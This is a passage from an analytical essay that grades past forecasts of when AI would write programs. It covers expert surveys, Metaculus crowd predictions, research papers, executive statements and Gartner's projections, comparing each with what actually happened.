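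Alexander's explanation is that most of these researchers had never thought about the question in those terms, so they made up an answer, and small cues in the wording changed it. That seems right, and it would also explain why the wording affected forecasts for the narrow tasks less, since it is easier to imagine a machine writing quicksort than a machine doing all human work. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Patrick Levermore (2023) compared the two wordings on ten of the narrow tasks. The probability question produced later forecasts for five of them, earlier ones for two, and the same ones for three.

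### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues ran the second survey mostly in September and October 2019. They contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences, received replies from 20%, and used forecasts from 296. They also wrote separately to the 2016 respondents to see whether they had changed their minds.

The 2019 survey changed two questions in ways that affect the comparison with 2016. It asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible. Public achievement is easier to check but should come later. The 2019 survey also asked for probabilities at 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50.

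The Python milestone stayed, and Zhang and colleagues added two about computer security. In one, a machine-learning system finds a serious vulnerability in widely used software, mainly by reading its code. In the other, a fully autonomous system beats the best human team in the finals of the DEF CON hacking contest, and the human team makes no substantial use of AI tools. These are the median answers:

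| Milestone | Years until a 10% chance | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code for simple algorithms | 5 | 10 | 15 | 8% | 40% | 70% |
| Serious vulnerability found by reading code | 3 | 6 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Winning the DEF CON finals | 3 | 5 | 12.5 | 2% | 20% | 50% |

Few people answered each question. The year questions had 11 respondents for Python, 12 for vulnerabilities and 16 for DEF CON. Each probability question had between 15 and 23 respondents.

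The Python answers look bad in hindsight. Codex was 21 months away, but at least half of the 11 people thought that even a 10% chance was five or more years off. One person put the 50% chance at two years, which was almost exactly right, and another put it at 100 years. The 23 people who got the probability question did somewhat better. A straight line between their one-year and five-year medians gives the event about a 14% chance by July 2021.

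The combined median forecast for Python in the 2019 survey was mid-2027, nearly eight years away, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait was about 0.2. The ratio for the 2016 group, which had seen three years' less progress, was 0.6. Asking about public achievement accounts for some of the 2019 overestimate, since respondents may have allowed extra time for a laboratory to decide to attempt the task, but it's unlikely to account for six years.

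The vulnerability forecast was very accurate. The combined median was the start of 2025. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program that comes with most phones and web browsers. The developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. If only flaws in released software count, the date moves about six months later, to May 2025, when the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that OpenAI's o3 had found a serious flaw in the Linux kernel by reading its code.

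The wording again made a large difference for the hacking contest. People who got the year question gave a 50% chance within five years, while people who got the probability question gave 20% within five years and 50% within ten. The combined median was late 2027. There seems to be no public record of an autonomous system winning the DEF CON finals by December 2026. It may never be possible to judge the milestone as written, because the best human teams now have strong reasons to use AI tools themselves.

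### Did Codex meet the quicksort milestone?

Alexander dates the Python milestone to 2021, and Levermore also counts it as met. Zhang and colleagues were apparently less sure. In June 2022, nearly a year after OpenAI described Codex, they named only two milestones that AI had achieved since 2016, one in poker and one in Atari games.

The dispute is about the words "given only". Codex was trained on public Python code, which must have included many copies of quicksort. If the rule covers training data, Codex had far more than a specification and some examples, so it fails. The history of the field gives this reading some support. In 2016 the main way to get a program from examples was to search for one that fitted them. A respondent who knew that work could easily have pictured a machine discovering quicksort from half-sorted lists, which is much more impressive than reproducing a textbook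 program from memory.

On the other reading, "given" describes what the machine receives when someone sets it the task. The StarCraft milestone in the same survey supports this. It required the machine to beat the best players "given a video of the screen", and nobody would take that to mean the machine could never have practised. The one-shot learning milestone is less clear evidence either way. It explicitly allows the system to train on other images, which might mean that training is ruled out unless a milestone allows it, or just that the survey's designers wanted to prevent a misunderstanding.

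The second reading is more natural. It fits how people usually talk about tasks, and a ban on learning from existing code would be strange in a survey of machine-learning researchers. But even on this reading, the evidence from 2021 is incomplete, because nobody seems to have tested Codex on lists being sorted, as the milestone specified. Chen and colleagues gave it plain-language descriptions, often with worked examples of inputs and outputs.

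A strict judge could therefore require a system to work out an unfamiliar algorithm. Contest problems require something close to that, and after OpenAI's perfect ICPC score in September 2025, even a strict judge would find it hard to deny that the milestone had been reached. The 2016 researchers' forecast was about a year too early by this standard and about three years too late by the natural one. The 2019 median of mid-2027 is too late by both.

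If the system must never have seen human code, the milestone has not yet been met. Probably very few laboratories are interested in that version.

### How good were the 2016 forecasts overall?

One milestone isn't enough to judge whether a group forecasts well. In early 2023, Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, checked all 32. He counted a milestone as feasible by a given date if a laboratory had publicly achieved it no more than a year after that date. He was therefore testing the researchers' expectations of what would be feasible within about five and a half years of the survey.

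He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.19. He later changed his rulings on two milestones (beating the best StarCraft players and explaining a machine's moves in a game), which raised the score to 0.21. Assigning 50% to every milestone would have scored 0.25.

Levermore also calculated that the researchers' revised score would have been 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to take two-thirds as long. So as a group they were neither much too optimistic nor much too pessimistic about AI in general. When he shuffled the forecasts randomly among the milestones, the score was 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest.

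That last conclusion is weaker than it looks, because 0.31 came from a single shuffle. With his revised rulings, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A harder test is to compare the researchers with someone who knew only that they expected 9 of the 32 milestones and gave every milestone the same 28% chance. That person would have scored 0.22, almost exactly as well as the researchers did. The survey was therefore useful for guessing how many milestones would be reached but gave very little help in guessing which ones.

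The researchers' error is partly due to Levermore's method. The researchers had given dates for only certain probabilities, and he rounded each forecast down to the nearest of these. For the Python milestone, they gave a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, so he counted their forecast at five and a half years as 10%. The milestone happened, so the squared error was 0.9², or 0.81. A straight line between the two points would give 24% and an error of about 0.58. Six milestones received the maximum penalty of 0.81, and together they make up about 70% of the researchers' total error. Five of the six involve understanding or producing speech, text or code.

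If Codex doesn't count as meeting the quicksort milestone, the researchers' overall score improves from 0.21 to 0.19, because they had thought the milestone would probably take longer.

### Forecast dates that slide with the calendar

Before looking at the next round of forecasts, Alexander graded the 2016 ones much as Levermore did, and was impressed. By his count, the researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late.

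AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022 with almost identical questions (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The Python milestone was still on the list, and according to Alexander, the median forecast for it was 2025, four years after he thinks it was reached. Respondents also forecast 2027 for a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker, although one had beaten top professionals in 2019.

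Such questions may be an unfair test, since a respondent who sees an old achievement on a list of future milestones might reasonably assume the question means something harder. Alexander found a fairer test in ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. His judges ruled that it met five of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

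Alexander's explanation is that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable for the difficulty of the task, whatever the year. They give easy tasks a few years and moderately hard ones five to ten. If people answer this way, their forecast dates will move later with each survey. Someone who says "six years" in both 2016 and 2022 will be off by one year the first time and five years the second if the event happens in 2023. Alexander found that the dates moved by a median of three years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, about halfway between the zero years expected if people kept to a fixed date and the six expected if they kept to a fixed wait.

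The Python milestone fits this pattern at first, with a median answer to the year question of ten years in both 2016 and 2019. The six people who answered the question in both surveys moved their combined date from mid-2024 to late 2026. By 2022 the median had dropped to about three years, but Codex was already a year old.

Whether the dates for other milestones moved later between 2016 and 2019 depends on how the forecasts are combined. Zhang and colleagues report that 13 of the 18 repeated milestones moved earlier, using separate medians for the curves' shape and scale. When the curves are averaged instead, their tables show 11 of the 18 moving later. Since the 2019 respondents were forecasting public achievement, we should expect somewhat later dates even from people who hadn't changed their minds.

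The 2022 results should lower our opinion of the 2016 ones. Researchers in 2016 may have given their usual estimates of how many years away the tasks were, at a time when those estimates happened to be about right. That would be consistent with how poorly their forecasts did against a flat 28%, and with the 2022 survey, where Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers expected AI to achieve the tasks and what happened.

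*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for the other 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. The survey also added a much harder coding task, building a payment-processing website from scratch, and respondents gave it at least an even chance by 2028. A leading laboratory's AI could very probably have built the website by early 2026, when agents were already completing software projects that would take people months.

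### The coding and mathematics milestones in December 2026

The same researchers thought the mathematics milestones were far harder than writing quicksort. One was to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90.

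The other milestone was to come up with theorems that top mathematics journals would publish and to prove them, "routinely and autonomously". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. This shows that AI can prove publishable theorems. A strict judge could still say the milestone hasn't been met, because people had posed the problem long before.

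| Milestone | 2016 median | 2019 median | Ruling in December 2026 | Ratio for 2016 | Ratio for 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2027 | Met, July 2021 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Serious vulnerability found by reading code | – | 2025 | Met, November 2024 | – | 1.0 |
| Winning the DEF CON finals | – | 2027 | No known win | – | At least 0.9 |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2031 | Met, November 2025 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
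| Proving publishable theorems | 2059 | 2041 | Met by September 2026, on a generous reading | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The whole job of an AI researcher | 2096 to 2140 | – | Not yet | At least 0.1 | – |

The 2019 researchers forecast both mathematics milestones more accurately than the 2016 researchers did, but they forecast Python less accurately. They cut the expected wait for the Putnam milestone from 34 years to 12. So their predicted dates did not all move later just because the survey was later, and their poor Python forecast was not part of a general pessimism about machine reasoning.

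Both groups put the milestones in the right order, with Python before the Putnam and the Putnam before publishable theorems, but they misjudged the time between them. In 2016 the researchers expected about 35 years between a machine writing quicksort and a machine proving publishable theorems, and it took about five. Even the much larger group surveyed in 2023 expected a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem to take 27 years, and OpenAI's solution came in three.

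## What did the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus predict?

On the one question about automated programming that we can score from these years, the Metaculus crowd did about as badly as the researchers surveyed in 2019. The researchers answered quickly and were not scored. People who forecast on Metaculus choose their own questions, can change their answers until a question closes, and gain or lose points when it resolves. If the surveys were inaccurate because the researchers answered in haste, the Metaculus crowd should have done better.

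### How the site combines forecasts

Anyone can register on Metaculus and make forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, users enter a probability. On a question about a date, they spread their probability over a range of dates, and the site combines these spreads and displays a median and quartiles.

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts in two ways. The Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users who have done well in the past, then "extremises" the result, which means moving it further from 50%. The usual argument for extremising is that people hold different evidence. If ten people with ten different reasons each say 70%, all ten reasons together probably justify a number above 70%.

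Some Metaculus users are superforecasters, though Alexander points out that superforecasters aren't always experts in the subjects they forecast. Most people who forecast on AI do so only occasionally. By early 2023, 64 yes-or-no questions about AI had resolved, and 2,052 users had made 10,497 forecasts on them, an average of about five each.

### "When will programs write programs for us?"

The question that can be scored is Metaculus' *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016). It opened on 31 December 2016 and closed on 1 January 2020, and 170 people forecast on it. Nobody could add or change a forecast after it closed, so the figures that the site still displays should be the crowd's final view:

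- **25% chance by:** 27 March 2023
- **50% chance by:** 16 November 2026
- **75% chance by:** July 2032

The question resolved to 7 July 2021, almost certainly because OpenAI published the Codex results that day. The question's title could describe several of the six events, but only the easiest, writing short functions from a description, fits that date. No system could yet match strong humans in programming contests or reliably repair a large codebase.

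The event came more than 20 months before the crowd's 25% date and more than five years before its median. At closing, the crowd expected a wait of 6.9 years. The actual wait was 1.5 years, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait is 0.2. If we assume the crowd's probability rose in a straight line from zero at closing to 25% in March 2023, it gave the event roughly a 12% chance of happening as early as July 2021.

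This is a bad miss, but even a well-calibrated forecaster should miss this badly about one time in eight. Having 170 forecasters adds little evidence about their calibration, because they were all forecasting the same event, which surprised nearly all of them.

The ruling was also somewhat generous. A strict judge would have dated the event to March 2023, the same month as the crowd's 25% date. That would still be early, with a ratio of about 0.5, but no longer much of a surprise.

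The range of dates may have made the crowd look less sceptical than it was. The scale ended in January 2050, and according to Metaculus, all of the site's older questions had closed bounds, so even users who thought machines would need until 2070, or would never manage it, had to put all their probability on dates before 2050. Removing the limit could only have moved the median later.

### What the crowd knew in January 2020

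In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs of English. The question stayed open for more than ten months after that, so users had plenty of time to react. When it closed, the median predicted date was still almost seven years away.

In hindsight, GPT-2 was a strong clue, since Codex was a larger model of the same family with extra training on code. But GPT-2 wrote English, so a forecaster would have had to guess that a model built to continue text would overtake search methods designed for programming.

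The question also closed at an unlucky time, about five months before OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-3. One of the main advantages of a site like Metaculus over a survey is that users can update their forecasts in response to news, but the most informative 18 months came after this question closed. People who saw GPT-3 write small pieces of code in July 2020 might well have moved their dates much earlier if the question had still been open.

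It is fairest to compare the crowd with the researchers who answered the 2019 survey a few months before the question closed. Their median for the quicksort milestone was mid-2027, and the crowd's median for its own question was late 2026. The two events aren't identical, but both groups expected machines to write simple programs in about seven or eight years, and both were wrong by about the same amount. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were closer, with a median of 2024, even though they had three fewer years of evidence.

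Metaculus also scored the crowd's forecasts in two ways. The baseline score compares a forecast with spreading probability evenly over the question's scale, which earns zero. The crowd earned 9.3, a little better than having no opinion. The peer score compares a forecast with those of other users. The crowd's combined forecast earned 31.4, so combining the forecasts produced a better result than the typical user achieved alone.

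### Two coding questions without a usable early forecast

Two other Metaculus questions sound similar to this one. The first, *Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030?*, by the user Anthony, is about a narrower problem. Its tags include the card games Hearthstone and Magic: The Gathering, the languages Python and Java, and DeepMind. These tags fit DeepMind's card-game dataset from 2016, so the task is probably to turn a card's printed rules into a working program.

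The 108 forecasters gave this a median chance of 63%. As of late 2024, the question had closed but not resolved. There is no evidence that the forecast predates Codex, and 63% would have been bold in 2017 but cautious in 2022, so it gets no score here. If the question resolves "yes", which now looks likely, the crowd's Brier score will be 0.14. The word "reliable" leaves some room for argument, since a program can handle a thousand cards correctly and fail on the next.

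The other question, "When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?", has attracted far more interest. It was still open in October 2025, when Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page that collects such questions, listed 627 forecasters and a median forecast of 24 April 2028. That median can't show what people expected before 2020, so this question gets no score either.

The question's criterion shows how hard it is to write a forecasting question about programming. It resolves when an AI system could, if asked, build a general-purpose programming system that could in turn write a speech-recognition system "from scratch". Some users have argued that existing models already qualify. Standard code for training a speech recogniser is under a hundred lines long, and any modern coding model can write it. The first step, training a new coding model, mostly requires following known procedures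 and paying for a lot of computing power.

Others take "from scratch" to require a new design. According to the question's background, a system this good at programming could presumably design better versions of itself, which supports this reading. But a system could follow a known recipe without being able to improve it. If half the users are forecasting when a system will be able to follow the recipe and half are forecasting when one will be able to improve it, their combined median isn't a forecast of either.

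### Are AI questions harder to forecast?

One programming question can't show whether Metaculus is good at forecasting AI. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, looked at all the yes-or-no questions that had resolved and compared the site's forecasts with a rule that needs no knowledge of the subject. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a "yes" from how earlier questions in the same category turned out:

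Chance of "yes" = (1 + number resolved "yes") / (2 + number resolved)

If ten earlier AI questions had resolved, three of them "yes", the rule would give the next one a chance of 4/12, or 33%. These are the average Brier scores over the whole time that each question was open, with the number of questions in brackets:

| Forecast | AI questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 0.248 (56) | 0.247 (1,372) |
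| Community Prediction | 0.210 (64) | 0.127 (1,735) |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.160 (64) | 0.122 (1,735) |

The counts differ because Grilo left out questions that belonged to a group when applying Laplace's rule, while the site's own scores include them.

Grilo equates the crowd's score of 0.210 on AI questions with giving a 54% chance to everything that happened and 46% to everything that didn't. The crowd's score on all questions is equivalent to giving 64% and 36%. So the crowd knew something about AI, but much less than it knew about elections, wars and the other things people forecast on Metaculus.

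Alexander makes some mistakes when he retells this comparison. He gives the improvement over Laplace's rule as 0.88 for AI questions and 1.25 for all questions, but an improvement of 1.25 is impossible because Brier scores run from 0 to 1. Grilo's figures for the Metaculus Prediction are 0.088 and 0.125, so Alexander seems to have misplaced the decimal point. He also says the improvement on AI questions was only about half as big, when it was about 70% as big. The Community Prediction did really poorly on AI questions, with less than a third of its usual improvement.

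An earlier post by Grilo, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023), was more critical. It used a smaller set of AI questions, on which the Community Prediction scored 0.237, and described this as close to random. Even a forecast of 36.5% on every question, matching the share that resolved "yes", would have scored slightly better (0.232), though nobody could have known that share in advance.

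Metaculus replied that the crowd's score on all 64 AI questions was 0.207, far better than chance. Its staff simulated a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right and found that even this crowd would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a fair defence of the real crowd's calibration, but it doesn't show that the crowd knew much, because good calibration doesn't require insight.

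Metaculus explains the gap by saying that AI questions are harder than most. Alexander suggests that Metaculus users may also know less about AI than about other subjects. The table gives his explanation some support. Giving more weight to users with good records and extremising the result barely helped on questions in general, but it cut the error on AI questions by about a quarter. If AI were equally unpredictable for everyone, it wouldn't matter much whose forecasts got the most weight.

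*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a review by Prieto (2023), gives some similar evidence. In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran a separate series of AI questions for a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. On questions with a numerical answer, they averaged 1.77 on a score where higher is better and a forecast spread evenly across the possible answers earns zero. In a later tournament with prize money, the average was 0.70. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough.

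In Metaculus' own analysis, however, weighting users by their track records helped less on the yes-or-no questions than Grilo's figures suggest, and it made forecasts slightly worse on AI questions answered with a date or number. Both explanations are probably partly right, but 64 questions are too few to tell how much each contributes.

The gap remains for forecasts made equally far ahead. A year before resolution, the Community Prediction scored 0.145 on questions in general and 0.254 on AI questions, and the AI score was slightly worse than always saying 50% would have earned. Only 13 AI questions had been open that long, but long-range forecasts are the kind that matter for automated programming.

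### Did the crowd usually expect AI too late?

A reader of Grilo's earlier post suggested that people might see one-sided evidence about AI, or respond to evidence in a one-sided way. If so, their errors should lean in one direction. The programming question might suggest that Metaculus users were too sceptical, and at first glance the other date questions point the same way. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) found that seven of 41 AI date questions had resolved. Six of the seven events came before the crowd's median date, and five came before its 25% date.

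Dillon saw that this evidence left out events that were going to arrive late. Most of the questions were about events many years away, and in 2021 such a question could have resolved only if the event had come early.

To avoid this, Dillon looked at all 41 questions and checked how many the crowd had expected to resolve by then. It had given five of the events at least a 75% chance of happening by that point, and only two had. On yes-or-no questions about whether a development would occur by a given date, the typical forecaster expected about 17 of 41 to happen, and 11 did. Most of these questions were open for less than three months. The evidence weakly suggests that users expected AI to progress faster than it did.

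Prieto's results help reconcile this with the programming question. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the tournament's forecasts in 2019, and 69 of the 111 questions had resolved by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but forecasters underestimated how quickly models would improve on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

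Prieto doubts that all of these measures are very informative about AI, since some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Still, writing a short function that passes its tests is much more like a benchmark than a count of papers. The forecasters in the 2016 survey also made most of their largest errors on tasks involving speech, text or code. A crowd could therefore be slightly too optimistic about AI in general and still predict that automated programming would arrive years later than it did.

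## What did the people who built and sold programming tools predict?

Metaculus users mostly followed automated programming from the outside. The people who built programming tools knew what their prototypes could do, and the people who sold the tools knew what customers would pay for, so both should have had an advantage as forecasters. It's hard to tell whether they did, because most of them never gave a date.

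### The Oak Ridge paper

In December 2017, Billings and colleagues at Oak Ridge predicted that machines would write most of their own code by 2040. Their paper opens with one researcher asking another how hot a cup of coffee will be after ten minutes, "under standard assumptions". The second researcher has to work out what those assumptions are, recognise that a standard heat-flow equation applies, and write a program to solve it. Billings and colleagues ask whether the second researcher has to be human, and suggest that by 2040 the answer "might very well be no".

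The paper's argument starts from the claim that the main technologies already existed. The paper lists DeepCoder, software that automates the design of machine-learning systems, a US defence programme on machine learning, and tools that generate code from diagrams. Codex came from language models, which aren't on the list. The closest item is autocomplete, which appears only as a fallback in case people still had to write some code. They might then spend more time using suggestions than writing new lines. Something like this had happened at Google by June 2024, when AI completed half the characters in its code.

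The paper then argues that there would be a strong need for machine-written code. Supercomputers were starting to combine many kinds of processor, and the difficulty of writing efficient code for all of them might push someone to build machines that could do it. The need was real, but Copilot's first customers were ordinary programmers who wanted to type less.

The prediction about adoption has held up best. New languages for supercomputers had mostly failed to catch on because scientists had to learn them and install their tools. Machine-generated code requires neither, so the authors expected people to adopt it quickly. They were right. Within three years of the Copilot preview, 62% of the developers in Stack Overflow's survey were using AI tools.

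None of this explains why the date should be 2040. The paper doesn't measure a trend, such as what code generators could do in 2012 and in 2017, or estimate how far they still had to go. The same argument would support 2025 or 2060 equally well. The paper's one comparison suggests that machine-generated code might be as common in 2040 as self-driving cars would be "in the next couple of years", but self-driving cars were still very rare two years later.

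The paper contains two forecasts. The first is that machines would handle requests like the coffee problem, which takes a short program, some physics and a few sensible assumptions. GPT-4 could do this in March 2023, about five years into the predicted 22-year wait, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait is about 0.2. The second, larger forecast is that machines would write most code. This came true at Anthropic after about eight years, a ratio of 0.4. For the world as a whole, the question is still open after nine years, so the ratio will be at least 0.4.

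These ratios treat 2040 as the authors' best guess. But "by 2040" is a deadline, and someone who thinks 2030 is the most likely year can honestly say it. If 2040 was meant as a deadline, the forecast will probably turn out to be right, but it was much less informative.

Computing's *AI will replace coders by 2040, warn academics* made the paper's claim sound stronger than it was. The article describes the researchers as certain, and has them predicting that machines will write code better and faster than the best human programmers. Neither claim is in the paper. The researchers were more interested in what scientists should do once machine-written code was common, and much of the paper lists the research this would require. Their own laboratory was an obvious place to do that research. The year 2040 was close enough to justify starting work, and far enough away that nobody would check the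 forecast for a long time.

### The specialists who gave no date

The researchers who knew most about program synthesis were more careful. Neither Gulwani and colleagues in 2017 nor Solar-Lezama in 2018 offered a timetable. Rastislav Bodík, another leading researcher in the field, gave a keynote in 2015 with the title *Program synthesis: opportunities for the next decade*, which sounds like a forecast with a ten-year horizon. The summary of a version from January 2016, in the programme of the programming-languages conference POPL (2016), shows that it was a list of four challenges:

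- Synthesizers could produce only small, simple programs, so large software would need ways to divide the work into modules and refine it in steps.
- They needed to find out what the user wanted through a dialogue, without just asking for more examples.
- Building a synthesizer for a new problem had to become easier.
- Synthesis could extend to new kinds of product, such as compilers and whole programming languages.

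Bodík didn't say when anyone would meet these challenges. By 2025, when his decade ended, AI was changing large codebases and people were routinely explaining in conversation what they wanted. So the first two challenges had largely been met, though with language models rather than the kind of search he was describing.

A member of Solar-Lezama's research group was just as cautious in June 2016. In a talk summary for PLDI (2016), another programming-languages conference, the speaker asked whether the field's work was done and answered that "the short answer is no". That answer was uncontroversial and of no use for planning.

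In March 2018, a group at Intel and MIT that included Solar-Lezama published the fullest statement, *The Three Pillars of Machine Programming* (Gottschlich, Carbin and colleagues, 2018). They divided the problem into understanding what the user wants, working out how to do it, and keeping the resulting program fast and correct as conditions change. On timing, they said only that it would take a large community "years of hard work".

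Some of their claims can be checked against later events. They named problems at the scale of a university programming contest as an open challenge. AI matched the average Codeforces competitor about four years later, and solved every problem from the ICPC World Finals after seven and a half years. They expected GitHub and the code in web pages to supply most of the data, and three years later OpenAI trained Codex on code from GitHub. They doubted that deep learning could make much use of tutorials and textbooks, and thought that learning from material written for people might require new methods. GPT-3, which learned from ordinary web text, arrived two years later. They also raised the issue of the copyright status of code from models trained on copyrighted code, which became the subject of a lawsuit against GitHub in 2022.

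So these specialists described many of the ingredients correctly but gave no date. One reason may be that their methods gave them little to extrapolate from. Gottschlich and colleagues report that search struggled to get beyond about a dozen lines of code. A forecast from that limit would have put large programs a very long way off. To give an accurate date, the specialists would have had to guess that a different method would get around the limit, and when.

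Leaving out the date also suited them. A research programme attracts money when its goal looks reachable but unfinished, and "years of hard work" fits that description whether the work takes five years or fifty. Intel, which sells hardware, had a further interest because the paper argues that hardware was becoming too complicated for people to program well by hand.

### "No coding at all"

Executives made bolder predictions. In October 2017 Chris Wanstrath, GitHub's chief executive, told programmers at a conference that "the future of coding is no coding at all", according to Business Insider's *The CEO of GitHub, which caters to coders, thinks automation will bring...* He thought people would someday create software by talking to a computer, while they concentrated on strategy and design, which he considered the most important part of the job. His prediction comes closest to "most new code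 written by machines", since people would still do that part.

The statement gets no score because "someday" isn't a date. GitHub's new features that day included security alerts and a news feed, but no product that would make the prediction come true. Copilot appeared less than four years later, but its first version helped people as they typed code. It was some years before programmers could hand over a whole task by describing it.

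In June 2018 Wanstrath returned to the subject with the investor Peter Levine in a podcast, *The End (and Beginning) of Programming* (Levine and Wanstrath, 2018). They discussed how to get from 20 million programmers to a billion, and Levine argued that the answer might involve the end of code. Levine's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in GitHub. GitHub stores software, so it would have many more potential customers if anyone could make software.

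Mark Cuban, a billionaire investor, told Bloomberg in February 2017 that "you might be out of work in five years", because computers would learn to write software better than people can. Money reported this as a warning to programmers, but the quoted words don't mention a job, and Jackson's *CUBAN: Don't go to school for finance* (2017), about the same interview, has finance in its headline. If Cuban meant programmers, he was wrong. Five years later Copilot was still in preview, and companies still employ software engineers in December 2026.

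About two years after that interview, Cuban told the journalist Kara Swisher that coders might be out of a job in twenty years. His date had moved from 2022 to around 2039 while the technology improved, so probably neither date came from much analysis. He also said in 2017 that in ten years there would be more demand for liberal arts graduates than there had been for programming graduates. That deadline is two months away, but he didn't say how to measure demand. Unlike Wanstrath, he had no obvious product to promote.

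### What would make Gartner right?

Gartner, a company that sells research and advice about technology, made the most precise forecast of the period. In October 2018 it predicted that by 2022 at least 40% of new application development projects would have "AI co-developers" on their team (Gartner, 2018). The forecast has a number, a date and something to count, but no definition of an AI co-developer.

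Gartner had made the same forecast in an earlier report, with more explanation. Alpha Software's *Artificial Intelligence & App Development Services Will Help Fill Talent Gap*, a blog post from a company that sells tools for building apps, quotes part of the report. Gartner expected co-developers to start with routine "plumbing" and move on to reviewing code and giving expert help with specialised tasks. Health Data Management's *7 top software development trends* lists a separate Gartner forecast for AI tools that manage software tests. Gartner would therefore probably have counted an assistant like Copilot as a co-developer, but not a testing tool.

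If "by 2022" means by the start of that year, the forecast was clearly wrong, since Copilot was still in preview. The end of 2022 is a closer call. Gartner (2024) later estimated that under 10% of software engineers at large organisations were using AI code assistants in early 2023. That looks far short of 40%, but the forecast was about projects, and a project might count if only one person on the team uses an assistant. Suppose that each team has five engineers and that each engineer independently has a 10% chance of using one. The share of projects with at least one user would be:

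1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41%

With a 5% chance per engineer, the share falls to 23%. Users also cluster, because some companies allow these tools and others ban them, which leaves more projects without a user. Even on this generous reading, Gartner's prediction probably did not come true.

It would be more natural to say that a team has an AI co-developer when its organisation has provided one. *Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2024*, a Gartner report from October 2023 (Baker and Khandabattu, 2023), cites a webinar poll in which 12% of enterprises were using coding assistants in production and another 27% were trying them out. A Gartner survey of 598 people in the third quarter of 2023 found that 63% of organisations had deployed, were deploying or were piloting them. Both sets of figures count organisations, and a company with one pilot may have hundreds of projects without an assistant.

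If pilots count, the forecast came true by the third quarter of 2023, less than a year late, a ratio of about 1.2. Gartner (2024) still put the share of enterprise engineers using an assistant at under 14% in early 2024, so the forecast took longer to come true if most of the team has to use one. Stack Overflow's figure for May 2024 is higher, at 62%, probably because it includes any AI tool, even a chatbot in a browser, and isn't limited to large organisations.

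Gartner was therefore probably wrong, but not by much. It did better than the Metaculus crowd or the researchers surveyed in 2019 did in their forecasts about writing short programs, and in 2018 no product did what Gartner described. Gartner may have been partly lucky, since the report that Health Data Management drew on contains a hundred predictions, and some of so many are bound to be nearly right. Gartner's clients also pay to hear about change before it arrives, so the company has little reason to predict that things will stay much the same.

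Its competitor Forrester was more cautious. In *Predictions 2018*, it said that companies learning to train AI models would find them useful in 2018 for speeding up their own software development, and it reassured developers that demand for their skills wasn't falling. The first prediction is too vague to check. It also assumed that companies would train their own models, but most ended up paying for one that someone else had trained.

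### Software 2.0

Many programmers also expected their work to change, but not always in the way it did. In *Soon, The Only Tech Jobs Will Be Design Or Data*, Mcafee (2017) repeated a friend's prediction from a few years earlier that application development would have only two jobs in the very near future, user experience design and data science. This had not happened by January 2017, when Mcafee was writing.

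Andrej Karpathy, then in charge of AI at Tesla, gave a much more careful version of the idea that November. His essay *Software 2.0* describes ordinary software, or Software 1.0, as instructions written by a person. In Software 2.0, a person collects examples of what the program should do and chooses the general shape of a neural network. Training then finds the millions of numbers, called weights, that make the network behave as the examples require. These weights replace the instructions that a person would have written.

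Karpathy expected neural networks to make a lot of human-written code unnecessary, whereas the six events all involve machines writing that kind of code. A network that recognises faces does the job of the old face-recognition program without containing a machine-written version of it. His examples included speech, translation and the game of Go, as well as a database component that was replaced by a neural network up to 70% faster.

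Karpathy indicated timing only with the phrases "in the short term" and "in the long run". In the original version of his essay, he predicted that many "programmers of tomorrow" would collect, clean and label the data that networks learn from instead of writing intricate programs. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017) preserves this passage, which is missing from a later version of the essay.

Neural networks took over much of the work that Karpathy listed, but the amount of ordinary code didn't shrink. By 2026 AI was producing enormous amounts of it, in the same languages that people use. In a 2025 talk, Karpathy updated his scheme by adding Software 3.0, in which people program a language model in English and the prompt is the source code (summarised in Trencseni, 2025, *Karpathy*).

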